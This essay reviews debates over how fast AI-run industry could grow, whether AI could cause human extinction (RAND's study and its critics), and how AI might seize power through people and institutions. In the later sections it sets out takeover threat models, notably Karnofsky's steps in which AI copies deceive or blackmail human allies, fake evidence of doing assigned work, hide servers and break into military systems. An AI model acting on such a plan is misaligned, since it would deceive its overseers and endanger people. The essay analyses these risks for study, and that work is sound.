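The result does not depend much on how long construction takes. Binder's figure for delays assumes that the materials in a new building sit unused for six months on average, which corresponds to about a year of building work. If they sat unused for two years instead, and there were no other delays, the doubling time with plants staffed day and night would rise from 0.9 years to 1.4.

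The cost of robots matters more than he suggests. He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, replaces labour worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate, but by his own figures the doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to 1.5. That is still extraordinarily fast, but it is a large change. Replacing a worker could also cost far more than ten times his central figure, because the estimate he uses for the computing power needed to match a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

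Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would do little harm, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the natural resource that would run short, since growing the economy several times over would exhaust the cheap supply. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. One reader pointed out that Binder had allowed for only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed that this was too little.

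Binder considers his estimate conservative because he assumes production methods designed for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines ways to go faster, such as leaving out factory features that exist only for staff comfort and putting up cheaper, less durable buildings.

### Why the starting stock matters

How long an industry takes to reach a given size depends on its starting size as well as its doubling time. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million, a 10,000-fold increase, takes about 13 doublings. The table shows how many years it would take to reach 100 million robots from different starting points.

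| Robots at the start | Doublings needed | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 13 | 26 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 27 |
| 1 million | 7 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 million | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Binder expects the early growth to be faster than this. He thinks that if AGI arrived today, robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines within a few years. Going from 10,000 to 20 million takes 11 doublings, so doing it in four years would mean doubling about every four months. This is possible because human workers in existing factories could make the robots, as they now make cars, without needing earlier robots to build them.

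The rest of the economy would take longer to change. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools that the new factories would need, and power stations need a lot of capital. He therefore allows several years for the build-up, even if the AI and the robot designs were ready from the start.

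All of this assumes that people cooperate. An AI that killed everyone at the start would lose the human workers who allow the first robots to be built so quickly. With Byrnes's two robots, it would start at the first row of the table. It would not need 100 million robots to survive, but its robot population would be doubling from a tiny base while its chips wore out.

### People under AI direction, then robots

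AI might first speed up growth by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, describe this as the first of three stages. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology takes over, because small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones.

The first stage needs little new hardware. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch their work and tell them how to improve it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing workers closer to the level of the best would double output, running every firm as well as the best-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down.

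The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The three gains overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers. These firms also have better machines, which advice from an AI cannot supply. Twice as many workers would need more tools and electricity. If a fully automated economy would take four years to double its electricity supply, people with headsets seem unlikely to produce ten times as much before the economy is automated. A smaller gain would still help to build the first robots sooner.

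For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of around a year. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so they could have doubled that capital in about two years if everything they made had gone into it. Running factories all night and managing them better would shorten that time. The estimate agrees with Binder's, but Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting the approach, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

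Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on, so the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Something must stop this, and they look to biology for a limit. They suggest that robots could at best double in days or weeks, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

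A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* asked why evolution should set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could build. The reply was that this was a fair point, but that a fruit fly cannot rebuild an economy, so the true limit might be faster or slower. Another reader proposed skipping ordinary robots and growing large biological ones from insect-sized parts. A third answered that designing them would take a superintelligent understanding of biology, and that with that understanding the speed of factories would hardly matter. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and the third stage it describes is far more speculative than the first two.

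### The parts that machines cannot make

Binder calculates growth for a whole national economy with no foreign trade. A smaller industry, such as one that an AI built in secret or in a single friendly country, might be unable to make some of its own parts. Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of parts that a self-reproducing factory can make for itself.

In a detailed 1980 NASA study, members designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Earth would keep sending a few light parts that were hard to make, such as microelectronics, which the members compared to vitamins.

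Even a small dependence on imported parts can stop exponential growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 95% of its parts by weight. Each copy then needs five tonnes of imports. If the supplier can send only 50 tonnes a year, the factories can make at most ten copies a year in total. Ten factories could double in a year, but a thousand would grow by only 1%.

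Weight can also be a misleading measure of independence. Chips weigh almost nothing, yet an industry that made everything except its chips would stop growing when its stock of chips ran out. The world economy has complete closure, because it makes everything it uses, but no single country does. The United States, for example, has to import its EUV machines. Binder treats the United States as closed, which in effect assumes that American industry could make whatever it now imports at about the price it now pays.

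### Robot hands

Binder's growth rate depends on machines being able to do the work. Elsewhere in his series, he checks this by breaking down the jobs in a self-reproducing industry into tasks. More than half of the tasks need no body, because a remote worker could do them or an automated plant would not need them. Operating vehicles and machines accounts for 6%, and inspecting things or reading instruments for 8%. About a third require movement and manual dexterity. Roughly half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit a machine. The rest is outdoor work, maintenance and repair.

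Binder expects some of the work to be hard to automate. Machines are bad at handling floppy things such as cables, and people still assemble the wiring for cars mostly by hand. Robots also struggle with work that a person does by feel, such as fastening a connector out of sight inside a cabinet. Binder's informed guess is that if engineers had to automate everything today, they would fail on a few per cent of the tasks. He says that the rigorous method for construction work would be to grade every task, and that he has not done so.

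Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and co-founded several robot companies, is much more pessimistic about robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the billions of dollars now going into training humanoid robots will not make them dexterous, mainly because no robot hand has a sense of touch comparable to a human hand's. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

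Brooks thinks more data will not solve this, because companies are collecting the wrong kind. Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots on videos of people doing tasks, and a video does not record what a hand feels. He argues that machine learning worked for speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture, store and replay sounds and pictures in a form that suits human senses. Nobody has done this for touch, so he expects to wait more than ten years for the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. He is open about this commercial interest, and his argument does not depend on it.

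Binder replies that most work does not need hands like ours. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. A robot does not need to grip a drill when an engineer can fix the drill to its arm. Engineers can also redesign products so that parts snap together without delicate fitting.

One of Brooks's own examples gives some support to each of them. He describes a woman who took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long to do it. A robot four times slower than a person would be good enough for many jobs, because it could work 168 hours a week where a person works 40. However, the woman could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, so a robot without touch would be worse off than she was.

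More recent results favour Binder a little. Brooks cites a list of 15 household challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson set for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Binder says the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them, using simple grippers, within months of Holson posting the list. Holson then set a harder list, which no robot has completed. Brooks can fairly say that performing a task on video is different from doing it reliably all day, and that he was writing about humanoids that can replace people at any manual job. But a self-reproducing industry could use many kinds of machine, so Binder could be right about industry even if Brooks is right about humanoids.

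### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra stands by her forecast that this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when a good enough robot will exist and which human jobs will remain afterwards, and less about manufacturing than you would expect from those numbers. Lee says it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. If production began with 10,000 robots, reaching 100 million in that time would mean doubling every 9 to 18 months, which is close to Binder's rate.

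Lee agrees with Brooks that current robot hands are far behind human hands. Cotra suspects that robot bodies are better than they look and that weak AI is holding them back, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. This is hard to settle yet, because poor control software and poor hands make a robot look clumsy in much the same way.

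Lee's second concern is repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a failed elbow motor is not worth having, however well it works in between. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot produces about $5,000 of value a week, so it would have to last six weeks just to cover the cost of replacing it. Industrial robot arms already last for years, which suggests that durability is achievable, but they are bolted to the floor and do simpler work.

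Another possible bottleneck is tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that AI companies will train their systems on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, since doing so would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first answer is persuasive for chip factories, where profits are large, but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain, as the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do what those suppliers do, so the argument again depends on whether such robots will work.

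They also disagree about how many people an AI would still need along the way. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She imagines a halfway point at which AIs direct millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks the number would be far higher because the leftover jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a human for 1% of its work, someone has to be at that mine.

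Binder thinks leftover jobs are less of an obstacle. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could do the remaining tasks. Lee's point about location weakens this argument a little, since those workers would have to move and learn the job. But Binder is probably right that a few tasks that still needed people would not prevent very fast growth.

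Those few tasks matter much more if the question is whether an AI could kill everyone and survive. Suppose an automated industry does the work of 100 million people, and 3% of the tasks still need a human. The industry could grow enormously, but it would still stop if the three million people doing those tasks died. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way for years before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra thinks researchers should map the whole supply chain behind AI and track how many people it needs, but no one seems to have done this.

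Cotra says she would lengthen her timeline for the robot route if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next two or three years. Lee says he would shorten his if humanoids became much more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands were poor. He regards humanoids as the warning sign because he expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. Cotra adds that AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines, and the evidence about factories has little bearing on that route.

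### What the calculations assume

These calculations make a strong case that an industrial explosion is physically possible if AI can do human cognitive work and control suitable machines. A critic who says factories cannot multiply that fast has to find an error in the figures or a missing input.

Chips are the most plausible missing input. One reader of Binder's series expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to annual doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so it could afford to build many more chip factories. But he admitted that he had not studied the industry in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader category. His data could well hide one, because his figures for buildings and machines are split into only about 70 broad industries. A chip factory gets the average for electronics, although it is one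 of the most expensive kinds of factory to build. Dollar totals also don't show whether production depends on a single supplier such as ASML.

A different kind of objection comes from a person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an accompanying comment, they wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder assumes AGI and does not estimate when it will come or how probable each of his other assumptions is.

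One assumption is that engineers would have working robot designs, which Brooks and Lee dispute. A second is that investors would pay for the build-up. Another reader asked who would buy the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that rival states could spend without limit on weapons. An AI expanding its own industry would not need customers either, but it would still need someone's money and machines to start.

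The calculations also assume that governments would allow the construction. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-up, but thinks competition would make a complete ban very hard to sustain. Permission matters even more for a misaligned AI than for a company. An economy that devoted a sixth of its output to machinery would be impossible to hide, so the AI would need people to approve the construction and would then need to control what they had built. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure, but estimates of growth rates don't show who would control the factories.

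## Whether AI could physically cause human extinction

Humanity might be very hard to exterminate, even for an AI with its own factories and power stations. More than eight billion people live in almost every climate on Earth, and a few thousand survivors could be enough to continue the species. Some critics therefore argue that nothing an AI could do would kill everyone.

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tested this claim in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

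### The hypothesis

The three researchers asked whether an AI could exterminate humanity, leaving aside whether one would try. Their hypothesis was that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so an AI that destroyed civilisation but left a few villages surviving would not have refuted the hypothesis.

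The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario that the team could not rule out does not count against it. Examples also cannot prove the hypothesis, and the team examined three: nuclear war, disease and climate change. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, complains in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these. One reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked the Observatory for an example of another method. The request is reasonable, but the lack of an example doesn't show that no other method exists. The study is much better evidence about its three threats than about AI in general.

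### Nuclear war, disease and greenhouse gases

Vermeer thinks a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by this route.

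A commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet is less sure. It concluded in October 2026 that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI have "extinction potential" this century, though it considers both unlikely. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission expects a nuclear famine to affect every region, including those far from the fighting. This doesn't contradict RAND's finding, because a famine can affect every region without killing everyone.

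RAND takes disease more seriously. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The calculation is

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die).

Lawfare gives a world population of 8.3 billion. If a disease infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them, 830,000 people would survive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.7 million. If just 1% of people avoided infection, 83 million would survive however deadly the disease was.

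Vermeer's team at RAND sees isolation as the main obstacle to a pathogen causing human extinction. The team thinks it is probably possible to design one that kills nearly everyone it infects, but remote communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, and an AI would have to find a way to reach them. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route is likely, and does not rule it out.

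However, a few thousand survivors might not be enough. If one person in 10,000 survived and the survivors were evenly spread, a city of a million would have a hundred of them and a small town would have one. They would have to find each other and grow food. The report acknowledges that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity might die out later even if enough people survived at first. It adds that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everybody.

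The third case produced the most surprising result. The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic people make in a year would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. In the report, the team calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but admits that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

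The main obstacle here is the size of the operation. An AI would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide it from governments that monitor the atmosphere. The industry's suppliers, employees and electricity use would also have to go unnoticed.

### The four abilities

RAND concludes that an AI would need four abilities to cause extinction, and that without any one of them it would fail.

| What the AI would need | Material or social? |
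|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Neither, since this is about its goals |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Mostly material, though people could grant access |
| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | Material |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Social |

Arguments from material limits therefore bear on two of the four. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

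RAND may be wrong that all four are always necessary. The Sociable lists the report's minimum requirements for the greenhouse gas case, and the ability to operate without people is not among them. That makes sense, because gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI stopped working. An AI also doesn't need to intend to kill if a person using it does. In RAND's pathogen scenario, humans oversee and carry out the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), so AI's help to human attackers is a separate danger.

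The report says that extinction would not be plausible in any of its three cases unless someone intended it, but this is also open to dispute. Proponents often expect extinction as a by-product of something else the AI wants, as when the fictional Sable covers the Earth with power plants. A rough calculation shows how that might happen. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If that rate doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, it would reach about 10,000 terawatts in nine years. If the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels, the waste heat alone would then warm the planet about five times as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The next doubling would add as much heat again.

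In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists, one optimist objects to such scenarios on the grounds that the Earth does not have enough energy and materials for runaway AI, and that a system that destroys its surroundings kills itself. The first point needs figures to support it. The second is partly right, since machines also have to stay cool, but an AI could build cooling systems for its machines and let the farmland fail.

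In the waste-heat case, people would see what was happening for years, so the AI would already need to be in control to continue over their objections.

### Taking control first

The Observatory's main reply to RAND is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. People who seize power generally do it by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom by killing everyone they want to rule. An AI that had taken control this way could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

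The Observatory's example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and was followed by the country's surrender. If conquest needs so few deaths, calculating how hard it is to kill 99.99% of people is little help in predicting how an AI would begin one.

The example shows that control can be much easier than extermination, but it understates how hard control is. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when it dropped the bombs, and an AI would need something equivalent. German bombing also killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, but Britain did not surrender. Dutch people who gave in could expect to live under occupation, whereas people who suspected that an AI meant to kill them all would have less reason to stop fighting. The occupation ended after five years because other countries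 were still at war with Germany, so an AI that wanted permanent control would have to make sure no country was still fighting it.

RAND's study design is technically compatible with the Observatory's scenario, in which an AI takes control before causing extinction. RAND asked whether an AI could cause extinction, and an AI that ruled the world would have most of the abilities on RAND's list. But the obstacles RAND describes apply mainly to an AI that still faces independent governments. Taking control first would remove some of these obstacles but not others.

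| Obstacle in the RAND study | After an AI had taken control |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on nuclear launch | Largely gone |
| Too few warheads to kill everyone | Unchanged, unless it built more |
| Communities that isolate themselves | Still there, but it could search for decades |
| Governments monitoring the atmosphere | Gone, or working for the AI |
| Dependence on human maintainers | Unchanged until machines could replace them |

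The RAND study is therefore good evidence against a quick extermination by an AI that has not yet taken control, but weak evidence about what an AI could do afterward. A reader of the Observatory's post objected that bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately limited its scope to methods of extinction. RAND studied loss of control separately in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). The limited scope is legitimate, but assessing the overall risk of extinction requires considering both subjects together.

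The Observatory does not show that an AI could take control. It calls its own account speculative and says that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. Its reply moves most of the difficulty from killing people to ruling them, which makes the proponents' third premise more important but no more likely. Even control would not guarantee extermination. In the comments, the Observatory argues that a ruler can by definition do whatever it wants to a population, and cites genocides as evidence. But those rulers relied on many willing helpers, and an AI that planned to kill its helpers too would have to deceive them to the end or replace them with machines.

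### From "very hard" to "highly unlikely"

Vermeer writes in his summary that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". Near the end he adds that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could do it.

Some coverage left out the qualification. The headline of ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* says that AI "probably won't kill us all", and its text calls extinction "highly unlikely". The Sociable says that AI is "currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own". Even the Observatory, which wanted to show that RAND was overconfident, quotes the finding without the words about possibility, which makes it sound more confident than it was. The Los Angeles Times was more careful, reporting that safeguards stop AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present" but that this could change if governments brought AI into launch decisions.

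"Very hard" and "highly unlikely" are different claims, because the probability that an AI causes extinction on purpose depends on how likely one is to try as well as on how likely an attempt is to succeed. RAND examined only the second factor, and Vermeer's article gives no probability for it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt had a 1% chance of success. One attempt would almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts would be about 39%. In practice the first failure would alert people, so later attempts might have a much lower chance of success.

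ÓhÉigeartaigh's scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* gives another reason not to infer the probability of extinction from how difficult it would be to cause. Extinction from any cause would require events that have been very rare in history or have never happened, so the historical record provides little basis for an estimate.

### Deaths short of extinction

RAND's standard also leaves out almost all of the possible harm. With a population of 8.3 billion, the numbers are as follows.

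| Share of people killed | Deaths | Survivors | Extinction by RAND's standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 million | 8.2 billion | No |
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 4.15 billion | No |
| 99% | 8.2 billion | 83 million | No |
| 99.99% | 8.299 billion | 830,000 | No |
| 100% | 8.3 billion | None | Yes |

Someone who reads that AI "probably won't kill us all" is likely to feel safer, but would have only a one in 10,000 chance of surviving in the fourth row's scenario. An optimist's argument in *Why They Disagree* has the same problem. The optimist argues that some humans would outlive a collapse of civilisation because AI depends on people. The optimist may well be right, but still accepts that civilisation could collapse.

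In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a serious reason to treat extinction separately. He argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction prevents all later generations from living. Measures of harm to people now alive give a very different result. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* explains that the Lancet commission compared threats by the years of healthy life that would be lost. By that measure, if everyone alive had the same number of healthy years left, killing them all would be only about 0.01% worse than killing 99.99% of them.

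RAND's own Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment (2024), which Lathrop and Moon both worked on, used a wider standard that included the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also includes collapse, along with permanent loss of human control, and examines why safeguards and recovery might fail in each case. It gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

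People who estimate the probability of AI "doom" often leave the outcome vague. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the word means literal extinction to some experts, and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control to others. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is for a "catastrophic outcome". That estimate could be reasonable even if Vermeer's findings are entirely correct, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without reaching the most isolated communities.

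## Taking power through people and institutions that already exist

An AI without factories of its own could still gain power if the people who run existing factories obeyed it. Proponents of this argument think it makes most arguments about supply chains irrelevant to a takeover, though not to extinction. Critics reply that people who control armies, money and factories will not hand them to an AI just because it is clever.

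### Cleverness and control

In Understanding AI, Lee makes the critics' case by objecting to the chess game that Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison for a conflict with a superintelligence. Chess players start with identical pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Lee argues that a rogue AI would start with almost nothing, while governments and large companies already control what it would need.

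Lee's main example is the Second World War. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were useless until governments mobilised huge resources to enrich uranium and intercept messages, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman had no trouble staying in charge of people cleverer than themselves.

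Szilard's later experience supports Lee. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan, and it apparently never reached Truman. But Klaus Fuchs, another physicist on the project, helped change the balance of power without an army or a fortune. He gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The scientists also did only the research, while other people gave the orders, moved the money and guarded the gates. AI systems may eventually do all of those jobs.

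Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general version of Lee's point by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system can be extremely capable and have little power. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They add in AI as Normal Technology that the risks of AI arise when somebody deploys it. The distinction explains why a high test score is a poor measure of danger, but it doesn't show that people will keep their power, since they might give it away for money or convenience.

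Other critics doubt that an AI could lead a large human movement. Napoleon won followers through his presence and his victories, which a system that communicates by text would lack. If the AI used a human front man, it would depend on his loyalty. Governments could freeze its bank accounts and blockade any territory it held. Proponents answer that advisers have often ruled through monarchs, which is true, although some lost everything when the monarch stopped listening to them.

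Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers about very advanced AI treat it as a solvent that simply dissolves human institutions. A good reply to the critics therefore has to explain, step by step, how an AI would use its capabilities to gain power.

### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI would not have to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. He says systems about as capable as a person working remotely could do it by outnumbering people.

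His estimate of their number depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He adapts two figures from a report by Cotra and supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run a copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

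which is about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about five billion, and notes that it is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces.

The result is very sensitive to both inputs, as the table shows.

| Operations to train the model | Operations a second to run a copy | Copies that could run for a year |
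|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 30 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 300,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^15 | 30,000 |

Nobody has yet trained a model with close to 10^30 operations, but AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that human-level systems might arrive long before anyone does. An earlier arrival would mean a smaller starting population. If the first such system took 10^27 operations to train, Karnofsky's method would give only 300,000 copies. Running costs have also become harder to summarise, because many models now "think" at length before they answer, and a model that needs several attempts to match a human expert costs more per expert.

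Only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, according to the spending estimate mentioned earlier, so a company that stopped its experiments might be able to run ten times as many copies. Each copy could also work around the clock, more than four times as long as a full-time employee. With both adjustments, 300,000 copies would become the equivalent of roughly 14 million people. That is several times the size of the American armed forces, though far smaller than humanity.

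A reader of the Cold Takes essay asked whether the developer could afford to run all these copies after spending most of its budget on training. Karnofsky accepted that the first such model might use up everything its developer had, but replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably put in as much again once it had worked, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. This reply is good on money but weaker on chips, because other customers would be using most of them and new ones take months to make.

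### From copies to a headquarters

Karnofsky then describes how a population of AIs might gain control.

1. The copies earn money by trading, inventing things and doing skilled work. They rent more computers with it and find ways to run more copies on each one.
2. They recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge.
3. The allies rent servers and buy property, which becomes an "AI headquarters". On paper it belongs to people, so the authorities may not notice anything odd. Alternatively, the AIs take over a company's own servers and fake the evidence that they are doing their assigned work.
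4. From there they develop weapons, break into military computers and help to manufacture robots with hidden back doors, until governments hesitate to attack them.
5. AIs elsewhere, including those that people are relying on for defence, join in.

The early steps need little new hardware, but each has its own limits. Millions of AI traders would compete largely with one another, so their profits would not grow in proportion to their numbers. In the fourth step, the AIs would face the bottlenecks of ordinary industry if they had to manufacture weapons. They could avoid those bottlenecks only to the extent that they could take control of weapons others have already built, so it matters how many drones and robots governments connect to AI.

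Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce might not help. If people ran only a few copies, the world would have plenty of spare computing power, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system could hack or rent enough of that computing power to multiply.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He says civil wars have warning signs too, yet people still go from peace to fighting quickly when they see a chance of winning. A reader replied that humans would also start fighting once they saw a takeover coming, and that almost all of them would be on the same side. The analogy therefore supports both sides of the argument, since it suggests that a revolt and the resistance to it can both begin suddenly.

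The argument assumes that the AIs would work together. Karnofsky acknowledges this, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them. His essay shows that the number of copies could make such an alliance very dangerous, but it doesn't show that one would form.

### Helpers who are paid, persuaded or threatened

An AI that worked through people would need a way to influence them. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The participants did not know whether they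 were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had qualified through a tournament among more than a thousand online workers.

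| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool before trying again. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were.

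The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI to human speed and limited its replies to human length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

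In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

However, the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

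These results are some evidence against a prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. But nobody has tested the prediction properly. The debaters in these studies were trained, but they worked alone and had no AI to help them during the conversations. Changing an opinion about policy also requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little.

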